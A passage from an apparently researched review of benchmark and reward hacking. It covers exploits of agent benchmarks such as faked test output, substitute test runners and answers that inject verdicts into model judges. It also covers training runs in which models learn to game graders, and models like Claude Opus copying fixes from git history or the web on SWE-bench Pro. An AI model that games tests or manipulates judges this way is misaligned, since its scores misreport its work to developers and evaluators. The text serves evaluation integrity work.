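The 219 flaws BenchJack listed are best treated as possible flaws to check, because the agent's instructions are to record each one as detected but not yet verified. The ten working exploits used six of the eight kinds of flaw, but Wang and colleagues don't say how many individual flaws anyone confirmed.

Most of the flaws affect either a single task or the whole benchmark. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a flaw in one task can change the score by at most 0.2 points. An attacker would have to find and exploit 100 such flaws to gain 20 points. One flaw in a shared grader can expose all 500 tasks, as in the conftest.py example.

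Some flaws matter only in combination. AgentBench gives one of its grading programs control over the software that runs all the containers on the machine. This can't affect the scores unless someone can run commands inside that program. But the grader also runs eval on answers, so an agent could combine the two flaws to take over the whole machine.

Flaws can also overlap, so that fixing one of them doesn't lower an attacker's score. Many WebArena tasks accept any answer that contains the right word or number, so an agent could give every task the same answer, a list of every whole number from 0 to 999 followed by "yes", "no" and a few other common replies. WebArena also let the agent's browser open the local files that held the correct answers. While the agent could read those files, the list added nothing to the attacker's score. After a patch blocked access to them, the list still passed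 52 of 812 tasks, or 6.4%.

Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the right response to them is to declare failure. An agent that declares failure on every task passes 30 of 369, or 8.1%. A more capable agent would gain less from this trick, as in the summary.csv example.

Besides counting the tasks that use the faulty code, a maintainer can run an agent that returns an empty response to every task. Wang and colleagues recommend this test, and recommend treating any task the agent passes as flawed. It would have caught the τ-bench problem described earlier. The test takes little effort and no skill in attacking software, and a maintainer could run it before releasing the benchmark.

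Published scores can sometimes test a reported flaw too. FieldWorkArena, a benchmark of workplace tasks, has a checking function that confirms only that the last message came from the agent and ignores its content. If the official evaluation uses this function, every agent that replies should receive full marks. A wide spread of scores on the leaderboard would suggest that the official evaluation uses different code, in which case the flaw would still be real but would not have affected the published results.

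### Patches that stop one exploit

Wang and colleagues produced the patches by giving a second coding agent each working exploit and the list of flaws behind it. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but new attacks often succeeded. The table gives the share of tasks that BenchJack could pass without solving them.

| Benchmark | Before the patch | New attack after the patch | What the new attack used |
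|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | One answer that lists many possible values |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | Waiting three times, then declaring failure |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | Checks that run in the agent's own environment |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% | Configuration files in subfolders, and a fake copy of Python |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | Changes to a code library that the grader also uses |
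| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | Code that prints false test results |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | Fake testing programs |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | A fake version of the program that runs the tests |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | Correct answers recovered from public data |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | A score file written in advance |

Further rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on the first four benchmarks, where the patch had already cut it by more than half. The share reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld within three rounds, meaning that BenchJack found no more exploits there, though a better attacker might.

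Each failed patch looked for specific features of an earlier exploit, which a new exploit could avoid. On SWE-bench Verified, the patch rejected any submission that contained conftest.py or one of several similar files, so the new exploit put its code in an ordinary part of the program, which runs as soon as the tests load it. The code prints a list of passed tests in the format that the grader expects, then shuts everything down before the real tests begin. On SkillsBench, the patch deleted suspicious testing programs smaller than 4 kilobytes, so the new exploit padded its fake programs with comments until they were larger.

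Both patches blocked the first exploit in its original form but left its cause in place. The agent's code still ran in the same container as the tests, and the grader still relied on that container's output. Across the ten benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the grader reads material produced outside the agent's control. The patched version of SWE-bench Pro interprets the test results outside the container, cuts off the network and checks that no required test failed, which limited the new attack to programs written in Python.

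The study cannot establish whether demonstrations encourage narrow repairs, in which a maintainer blocks the demonstrated exploit and considers the problem solved. A coding agent wrote the patches, so the results may not carry over to human maintainers, and no comparison group received only a description of the flaw. The agent also had the list of underlying flaws, and in several patches it left notes saying that the shared environment was still a weakness. It had apparently identified the cause but could not remove it by editing the existing code. Maintainers may face the same obstacle, since moving the grader into a separate environment can mean rebuilding much of the benchmark.

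Some of the 100% result on FrontierSWE reflects the test setup rather than the weakness of the patch. The original software images for its tasks were unavailable, so the experiment ran on minimal substitutes. Several test scripts crashed on missing files before the patch's protections could start, which left the agent's score file untouched. Wang and colleagues report that the exploit also succeeded where the protections did run.

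These results suggest that a report should describe the cause of a flaw even when it includes an exploit. A description such as "the grader trusts a file that the agent can write" identifies what has to change. An exploit lets a maintainer check that one attack no longer works, but a maintainer who has only the exploit may mistake its failure for a repair. The better test is a new attack by someone who has read the patch.

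### Answers that fool a model judge

A language model acting as a judge has to read the answer it grades, and that answer can contain instructions to the judge. WebArena uses a model judge for some tasks and inserts the agent's final answer into the judge's prompt without marking where the answer begins or ends. An agent could write that the request has been satisfied and that the rules require a verdict of "correct", and the judge might treat this as part of its own instructions.

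Wang and colleagues describe this attack, but their full WebArena exploit does not test it. The exploit replaced the agent's language model with a script. Requests to the judge went to the same address, so the script also answered as the judge and approved its own work. A real agent could not take over the judge's role by submitting an answer. The exploit is sound evidence for the 335 tasks that WebArena grades only by matching text, where reading the answer file is enough, but not for the tasks that depend on a judge. A maintainer who receives a proof of concept should check for such shortcuts, because a high score can come from the way someone ran the exploit.

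In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues had already attacked a model judge directly. They targeted AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. They answered every prompt with the same irrelevant text, which imitated the layout of the judge's instructions to confuse it about what it was comparing. The text won 86.5% of comparisons after the benchmark adjusted for answer length. They wrote it without using the benchmark's prompts, so keeping the prompts secret would not have prevented the attack.

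*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes exploits that took far less effort. The judges tested there decide whether an answer agrees with a known correct one, a common arrangement in training. Several judges often accepted a reply that was only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". An agent could produce such a reply by accident, but would be unlikely to produce the carefully constructed AlpacaEval text without trying.

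The repairs so far are partial. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on extra examples in which empty openings count as wrong, and it resisted the replies they tried, but this does not guarantee that it will resist new tricks. The patch for WebArena puts the agent's answer between markers, removes any text that imitates the closing marker, limits the answer's length and requires the judge to give its verdict in a fixed format. BenchJack's next attack on WebArena succeeded only on tasks graded by text matching. This is mildly encouraging, but the attack used the same answer for every task, so it did not test the judge thoroughly.

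A maintainer can avoid these attacks by replacing the judge with a fixed rule, where the task allows it. The rule has to be strict enough to reject an answer that lists a thousand numbers.

### Whether a model would use these exploits

The main objection to all of these demonstrations is that somebody set out to cheat. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown frontier models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some of the exploits might be hard for a model to create. They reply that other researchers have documented models cheating on evaluations without being told to.

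That answer shows that models sometimes cheat, but not that they would use these particular methods. The exploits differ greatly in difficulty. Adding a nine-line file is easy for any model that knows pytest. The SkillsBench exploit replaces every testing program it can find, prevents them from being reinstalled and protects the score file from changes. A model is unlikely to do all of that by accident, and a monitor that reads the traces would have many chances to notice it.

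A stronger reply than the one Wang and colleagues give is that current models can find and build such exploits when asked. A commercially available coding agent wrote the ten exploits with little human supervision, so doubt about models' ability is no longer a good reason to dismiss a described exploit. A maintainer who demands a working exploit before fixing a grader will learn whether the flaw is real and how far it reaches, but not whether any model has used it.

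## Experiments on whether training exploits a known flaw

A coding agent told to build an exploit will look for one, but a model in ordinary training only becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. To test whether that is enough for a model to learn to exploit a known flaw, researchers train it against a flawed grader and check its work with a better one. The results range from almost no harm to a complete loss of the skill that the training should have taught.

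### Training tasks that accept wrong solutions

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often programming tasks accept a wrong solution. Rajan had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately incorrect patches, then ran each task's own tests on them. On SWE-bench Verified, finished in October 2025, 14 of 49 tasks accepted at least one incorrect patch, which the paper gives as 28.5%. Rajan also drew 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of 4,578 tasks for training coding models. Four produced no usable attempt, and 4 of the other 16 (25%) accepted at least one incorrect patch in tests finished in June 2026.

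These samples are small, so even if Rajan chose the tasks at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and from 10% to 50% for R2E-Gym. The SWE-bench sample also covers only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects. The rate depends on the attacker as well. The first round of attempts broke nine SWE-bench tasks, and two more rounds, which used the logs of earlier failures, broke another five.

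Rajan then used 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified to test whether real models score higher on the flagged tasks. The average pass rate was 25.6 points higher on the 14 flagged tasks than on the other 35. Comparing only tasks that people had rated as similarly difficult reduced the gap to 14.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.8 to 16.5.

That interval is much too narrow because it treats the 134 submissions as independent measurements, when they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If the flagged tasks happen to be easier in a way the ratings don't capture, nearly every submission will show the same gap. Suppose average pass rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points. Picking 14 of the 49 tasks at random would then produce gaps with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, so a gap of 14 would not be unusual. Even a real gap would not prove that models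 exploit the tests, since weak tests also pass honest attempts that are nearly right.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence that models benefit from these flaws. Rajan suggests testing this more directly by training on repaired and unrepaired tasks with the same amount of compute.

### The same training with weak and strong tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a version of that experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A related project, MBPP+, supplies about 105 extra tests per exercise, which catch many wrong programs that the original tests accept.

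Zhang trained the same model in two arms on the same 250 exercises. One arm used the original tests as its grader, and the other used only the extra tests. The arms were otherwise identical, and each ran for 400 steps (updates of the model). Zhang ran each arm five times with different random seeds and repeated the design with two other models. All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

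Before training, Zhang looked for the weak tests by having the untrained model write 16 solutions to each exercise. An exercise's leakiness is the share of solutions that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. Zhang calls this a static audit, although it involves running the model's solutions.

Zhang preregistered the main analyses before the data existed. In one of them, the audit predicted where training would reward wrong solutions. Across 216 exercises, leakiness and the later share of false positives among rewarded solutions had a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean that both put the exercises in the same order. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation. On the exercises the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded solutions were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

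In another preregistered comparison, Zhang checked for harm by testing both arms on 292 held-out exercises and grading their solutions with the extra tests. The arm trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance to treat any loss below 1.5 points as tolerable.

That limit was generous because training raised held-out scores only slightly, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, a second set of exercises. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the average gain. The experiment rules out a large loss of ability, but it can't show that weak tests would be harmless in a run that taught the model much more.

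The flaw had a much larger effect on the training score. Reward was 8.37 points higher in the arm with the original tests, but that arm had no matching advantage on held-out exercises. A developer who used training reward to measure ability would have been badly misled.

### "Selection, not learning"

Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. This part of the study is exploratory, meaning Zhang chose the analyses after seeing the data.

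Zhang's training method compares eight attempts at each exercise. Correct and wrong attempts that pass earn the same reward, as in the earlier summary.csv example. For the update to favour only wrong programs, every passing attempt must be wrong. This happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing attempt.

If the models were learning to exploit the tests, the share of false positives among rewarded solutions should have grown. In the main model, it was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to count as a trend. Zhang also collected new solutions from the untrained models for 11 recurring mistakes and looked at those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. In nine of the 11 cases, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these solutions as it was after training.

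A longer run might have produced a different result, so Zhang preregistered an 800-step experiment on the two smaller models, DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.2. Neither showed growth. This is good evidence of no growth for DeepSeek-Coder, but the experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise in Llama 3.2.

Some correct solutions were counted as "wrongly rewarded" because the extra tests have faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the main model and judged 47.6% to be wrong programs, with an interval of 36% to 61%. An earlier version of the judging rules gave 69%. In the other cases the extra tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, accepted only one convention or ran out of time. Part of the 8.37-point inflation therefore reflects strict extra tests rather than weak original ones.

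The evidence is inconclusive on whether performance suffers more on exercises with leaky tests. On held-out exercises of this kind, the main model scored 1.6 points higher after training with the strong tests, while DeepSeek-Coder scored 1.4 points lower.

### Flaws that training found and used

Zhang's false positives are ordinary programming mistakes that three tests failed to catch. Other experiments used flaws that reward one simple trick on every task.

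In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find rules in small logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several trains and says which ones go east. The model should answer with a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak grader checks only whether the answer sorts the listed trains correctly, so it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains by name. Anyone who reads the grader could predict this exploit. A strict grader renames the trains before checking, so a real rule still passes but a list of names fails.

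Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the model for about 500 steps, one with a weak grader and one with a strict grader. For the copy trained with the weak grader, scores from both graders rose together until about step 250. The weak grader's score then kept climbing while the strict grader's levelled off, and by the end they were 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. No gap appeared for the copy trained with the strict grader.

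The trick also appeared in released models. GPT-5 nano used it on 368 of 1,000 puzzles, while GPT-4o and several other models that had probably not had this kind of training never used it. The training does not always produce the trick. Olmo 3, an open 32-billion-parameter model, never used it, but a successor trained for longer used it 13 times.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted flaws in the grader for an arithmetic task. With a correct grader, training raised accuracy from about 20% to 90% in 500 steps. Random grading errors slowed the improvement but hardly changed the final accuracy. Consistent false positives did more damage. When the grader accepted wrong answers that were close to correct, it was accepting nearly every answer by about step 50, and accuracy stalled.

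The damage depended on which behaviour the flaw rewarded. One grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, so its accuracy levelled off below normal. Another grader accepted any answer containing "python". The model began writing imitation code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

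Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers with the trigger are better or worse than average before the trigger is rewarded. If a common trigger goes with bad answers, rewarding it teaches the model to give bad answers. Rare triggers of that kind tended to disappear. The grader's initial error rate predicted the harm poorly. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm.

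### Learned reward models and model judges

A reward model's weaknesses are harder to locate in advance because there is no faulty line of code to find. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied models that score each step of a mathematical solution. They first altered solutions using hand-designed methods, then searched for strings of text that would raise a flawed solution's score, and finally trained a small language model on the scores.

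A reward model called Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B resisted the text attack, and adding the optimised text lowered its scores. But when it was used to train a language model, it failed within 100 steps. The language model learned to answer every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". The reward model gave that sentence a perfect score because it contains no error, and accuracy fell to zero. None of the earlier checks had tried an answer without any mathematics. The empty-response test that Wang and colleagues recommend for benchmarks might well have exposed this weakness.

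With a different reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Accuracy was close to zero from the start because the competition problems were too hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The result is therefore strong evidence that the score was inflated, but weak evidence that the model lost ability.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence of declining answer quality in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a cheap language model to grade each answer against a fixed list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge graded the current model on separate questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the science questions,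 the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

The stronger judge is also a language model and can be wrong, but a constant bias would not make its score fall while the other score rose. The answers also became more repetitive at the same time. Removing a random part of the criteria at each step reduced the decline but did not stop it.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Flaw | Model size (parameters) | Result |
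|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Weak tests that miss different mistakes on different exercises | 1 to 1.5 billion | No growth in 400 or 800 steps |
| Helff and colleagues | Grader accepts a list in place of a rule | 7 billion | Gap opens near step 250 |
| Egashira and colleagues | Grader accepts near misses or a keyword | 1.7 and 7 billion | Accuracy stalls or collapses within 500 steps |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Reward model favours style or empty answers | 1.5 billion | One reward model fails within 100 steps |
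| Yang and colleagues | Cheap judge with fixed criteria | 1.7 to 8 billion | Quality declines after an early peak |

Model size does not explain the pattern, because models almost as small as Zhang's exploited other flaws. But all of these models are far smaller than frontier systems, and a more capable model might find tricks that Zhang's could not.

Training length matters more, but it is also only part of the explanation. Most of the flaws in the table took effect well before step 400, but some take longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training, describes a run in which accuracy had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9% by step 1,000 while the reward stood at about 0.50. Each step also changes the model more in some studies than in others, so 800 steps in one experiment may amount to less training than 400 in another.

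The type of flaw is the explanation that best fits the results. A keyword or an empty phrase earns reward on every task, so each update reinforces the same behaviour. But Zhang's models would have had to find a different wrong program for each exercise.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this idea on a very small scale, with 64 multiplication questions and a model of about 100,000 parameters. For every question, the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, training on a question where the grader accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer to other questions too, while training on a question where the grader rejects it makes the model less likely to do so.

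Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of rewarded answers. When each wrong answer was rewarded on only one question, training cut that share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was rewarded on every question, the share ended at 16%, a change within the margin of error. But with larger updates, this share rose by 60 percentage points, while training still suppressed wrong answers that were rewarded on only one question.

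Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about larger models. It only partly fits Zhang's results, because over 400 steps the share of false positives fell in DeepSeek-Coder but stayed level in the other two models. No experiment has compared the two types of flaw in a large model with everything else held constant.

### What a developer can forecast

An audit before training can show which exercises are likely to reward wrong solutions. Zhang estimates that repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 exercises would remove about half of the false positives. However, Zhang had the stronger tests to compare against, and a developer who has those can train with them instead. Without them, someone has to check a sample of accepted solutions by hand.

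A small sample will also usually miss rare behaviour. If a model uses a trick once in 1,000 attempts, 16 attempts have less than a 2% chance of showing it. Egashira and colleagues graded 256 attempts per step in their arithmetic runs, or 128,000 in all, so the same trick would appear about 128 times even if training never made it more common. An audit that finds no exploit in the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that the model will not learn one during training.

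Forecasts of harm are less reliable. The share of wrong answers that a grader accepts at the start is a weak predictor of the outcome. It is more useful to know whether one trick works on many tasks and whether it displaces correct work. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. One removed a wrong answer shared by all questions, and the other removed scattered errors. Accuracy was 8 points higher with the first repair than with the second, and 38 points higher when updates were larger.

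*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in its mathematical setting, the full training record gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the grader accepts. Developers therefore can't rely on the record alone, and someone has to check some answers independently. Yang and colleagues did this with a judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge, which they could afford because they used it only every 20 steps.

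Fixing the grader partway through training may not undo what the model has learned. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes training models on coding tasks with three kinds of planted exploit. The models began using the exploits regularly after 164 steps. They had almost stopped after 80 steps with a correct grader, but resumed within 22 steps when the flawed grader returned. When two of the three kinds were blocked, the models switched to the third.

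Repairing a flaw early is also risky, because new tests can reject correct work. When Rajan used a language model to write stricter tests, 65 of 105 rejected the official solution, and only running them on that solution reliably caught the mistakes. In training, such errors may do less harm than false positives. Egashira and colleagues used a grader that rejected every answer in English, and one model learned to answer in Chinese and still improved at arithmetic. But a model would learn nothing about a kind of task if the grader rejected every correct answer to it.

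A developer has little reason to wait for a training experiment before fixing a flaw that rewards the same trick on every task. Helff and colleagues used 64 high-end processors for about 48 hours per run to show that their model would exploit the weak grader, but the fix was only to rename the trains in each task before checking the answer.

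## Exploits found in real evaluations, and how maintainers responded

Researchers running experiments like these know about the flaw from the start, but maintainers of real evaluations have often learned of one only because a model was using it. SWE-bench, the larger collection of software bugs that includes SWE-bench Verified, is an unusually useful case because somebody publicly described the exploit before anyone reported a model using it.

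### Fixes left in the project's history

An agent working on SWE-bench receives a repository, which contains a program's code and a history of changes to it. The software Git keeps this history, and each saved change is called a commit. The agent should see the code as it was just before developers fixed the bug. Older commits are fair to read, since a human developer would have them too, but a later commit contains the solution.

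In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that also runs benchmarks, published a post about shrinking the images (packaged software environments) in which SWE-bench tasks run. In an aside, the author asked whether the images should include the commit history at all. The author thought a cheating model could reach later commits in some circumstances, but wrote "I believe this is unlikely to be a problem currently" and added that it could become one with future models.

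The script that prepared each repository had three relevant steps:

1. It copied the project from GitHub with its whole history, including commits from long after the bug.
2. It reset the copy to the commit just before the fix. A reset changes the visible files and the current branch, but it doesn't delete later commits.
3. It removed the remote, which is Git's link to the original project. Git then deletes its labels for the remote's branches, so many later commits no longer have a name.

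The third step, removing the remote, leaves tags in place because Git doesn't treat them as part of any remote. A tag is a label that developers attach to a commit, usually to mark a release. An agent could switch to the tag of a later release and read the repaired code. Commits without a tag also stay on the disk until Git clears them out, and a standard command can list them.

Anyone could have checked whether such tags existed by listing the tags in a single image. But the aside was not a bug report, and Epoch AI left the history in its own images because those images had to match the ones SWE-bench's scripts would build.

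Less than two months later, a public issue on SWE-bench's GitHub page showed Claude 4 Sonnet using the exploit. While working on a bug in pytest, the model found that later versions contained a fix and set out to apply it. The Epoch AI post's author concluded that models were already using the exploit when the post appeared.

The SWE-bench team called the flaw an ordinary bug. They had written code to hide later history and wrongly believed it was sufficient. They had read many traces without noticing the problem, and thought that only recent models exploited it, perhaps because of reward hacking in training. They released new images without the later commits and said that the flaw had affected a tiny fraction of runs, though at that point they had made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check old traces.

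CAISI later searched its own logs of five models, each of which had attempted 498 tasks once. Claude Opus 4 sometimes read later commits, but never the one that fixed the bug it was working on. OpenAI's o3 looked up newer code online on two tasks. These were the only successful lookups CAISI found in about 2,490 runs, which supports the team's view that the effect on scores was small in 2025, although the search could have missed cases.

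The Epoch AI post was therefore right that the flaw existed but wrong that models were unlikely to use it. Its author could probably have found evidence of use in existing traces, but nobody had looked.

### The same flaw in training and in SWE-bench Pro

Running `git log --all`, which lists commits from every branch and tag, can reveal the answer on many tasks. The previous section's experiments suggest that training readily reinforces a trick that works so widely. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model from Xiaomi, reports that training on the unrepaired images could teach a model to look at future commits. The model's developers tracked such attempts in a training run of another model, Qwen3-32B, by counting phrases such as "git log --all", though this count also includes innocent uses of the command. The developers switched to the repaired images for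 evaluation and applied the same fix to their own training tasks.

The flaw also appeared in SWE-bench Pro, which was released in September 2025 by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that tracks model performance, the original setup reset each repository to the right commit but left the later history in place. A user reported the leak in a public issue in 2025, and a second issue followed in 2026.

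Poolside, which develops coding models, found the flaw while training its Laguna M.1 model. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes how the model's SWE-bench Pro score jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the team suspected reward hacking and soon found traces in which the agent searched the history for the reference solution.

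They found the same weakness in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual, whose maintainers had removed other branches but not tags. SWE-PolyBench's published images were safe, but its code for building new images still had the flaw.

In May 2026 the startup Datacurve measured how often released models used the leak. It drew 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model review the traces, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each copied the fix from the history in more than 12% of reviewed runs. Those runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The Gemini models copied it in around 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

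With about 90 reviewed runs per model, a measured rate of 12% could reflect a true rate of about 7% to 21%, and repeated runs on the same tasks add to that uncertainty. Datacurve was also launching a competing benchmark, although it published its data and traces for others to check. The finding still shows that models were using the leak months after the first public report.

### How much the copied answers were worth

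Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, used an agent to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, one for each task. The agent saw the task and the full trace but not whether the run had passed (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). The agent concluded that the model had found the fix on the public web in 57% of runs and in the repository's history in 9%. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

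Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access except to approved package registries. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the model had needed the answer every time it retrieved one, the score would have fallen by about 55 points (63% of 87.1). It fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the answer. The factor (1 − *s*) in the first section's formula accounts for this.

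Scale AI's own *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. The other 114 amount to about 16 percentage points on a 731-task benchmark.

Both comparisons are imperfect. Losing legitimate online help would make the effect of cheating look larger than it is, and an agent that still found a way to the answer would make it look smaller.

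Estimates for the same model also differ. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing future history from SWE-bench Pro lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 6.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.3. But when Cursor removed both history and internet access, Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and Datacurve never saw GPT-5.4 use the history.

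The agent's instructions may explain some of this. Gupta and colleagues encouraged Claude models to use their tools heavily, with prompts such as "make 50+ tool calls", which may have led the models to search more of the repository. Jain notes that cheating attempts rose when Cursor told models to work without stopping. A maintainer therefore can't assume that a low rate of cheating in one setup will hold in another.

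Even a moderate effect can change a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% with open access and GPT-5.4 scored 79.0%. With access restricted, GPT-5.4 led 75.2% to 71.6%. Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%, and Cursor no longer treats Composer's standard score there as reliable. The finding is more credible because a company has little reason to invent such a result about its own product.

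### Why the leak was hard to close

After Poolside removed the later history from its copies of the tasks, its agents looked for the fixes on GitHub. Blocking GitHub was awkward because other parts of the evaluation needed it to install software. With GitHub blocked, agents tried package registries, web archives and other code-hosting sites, sometimes without success.

Some of these searches were hard to classify. On a task to reconstruct a computer-generated image, an agent found a well-known program for a similar problem and used it as inspiration. Adams and colleagues didn't count this as clear cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is part of a programmer's job. They added an instruction forbidding copying solutions from the web or the project's history, and cheating became less common but did not stop.

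Older copies of a benchmark can keep a flaw after its maintainers fix it. Cursor used images that predated SWE-bench's fix, so its agents could still read future commits. CAIS patched its own version of SWE-bench Pro but warned that the official images in Harbor, a widely used program for running agent benchmarks, might still have the flaw. The CAIS patch moves the original commit history to a hidden folder in the same container, where a more persistent agent might find it.

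Outside teams did much of the repair work. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that all four agentic benchmarks Poolside used could be cheated to some degree, through leaked history or web searches. Poolside used patched images to produce its reported scores and sent the fixes to the maintainers. Adams and colleagues describe both Scale AI and the Harbor team as very responsive.

Scale AI's new version, published in October 2026, goes further. Its images no longer contain the fixing commits, the agent can reach only the address of its own language model, and the grader applies the agent's patch in a fresh container. The fresh container matters because some agents that couldn't download a dependency built a fake one outside their patch. Their patches passed in their own containers but failed in fresh ones.

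A clean container would not by itself stop the conftest.py exploit described earlier, because that file is part of the patch. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that a clean container cannot catch forged material in a patch, so they also search patches for it.

### Two withdrawals by OpenAI

OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified for reasons other than leaked history. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published on 23 February 2026, describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in about 82 tasks (59.4%). The most common problem, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones.

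OpenAI also cited contamination, meaning that the models' training data probably included the bugs and their fixes. Contamination inflates scores, while overly strict tests lower them.

The audit was badly suited to finding exploits, because a task that accepts wrong solutions is easy to pass and would seldom be among the tasks that o3 kept failing. The 59.4% figure also does not apply to the other 362 tasks, which OpenAI did not audit.

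OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, although someone had already reported its leaked history in a public issue. The next day, someone who had audited 100 random SWE-bench Pro tasks publicly warned against the switch, arguing that the benchmark was much worse than SWE-bench Verified and that many of its tests barely checked the required behaviour. Another person audited all 731 tasks, judged 15% to 24% of them unsolvable, reported this to the maintainers and, by their own account, received no reply.

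OpenAI later reached a similar conclusion. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026, more than four months after the warning. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Investigating agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken. From these counts, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

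The early warning was right about the benchmark's quality but may have overstated the role of weak tests. OpenAI's engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in only 9.4% of tasks, and the supervised agents did so in 4.1%. Datacurve's audit also suggests this, since the grader accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time but rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

Before the retraction, frontier models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of those passes could be due to weak tests and others to copying, since an agent that copies the original developers' fix will pass even a test that requires details missing from the instructions. Such tests therefore increase the advantage of looking up the answer.

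The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI published its findings, because some models were copying solutions from the repository history.

Scale AI repaired the benchmark instead. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking flagged tasks. When they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the solution had to solve the task from the new text. Dan and colleagues changed 391 tasks and discarded 89. Together these make up 66% of the benchmark, but that doesn't mean 66% of the grades were wrong, since 223 of the repaired tasks needed only changes to their grading files, such as running fewer irrelevant tests.

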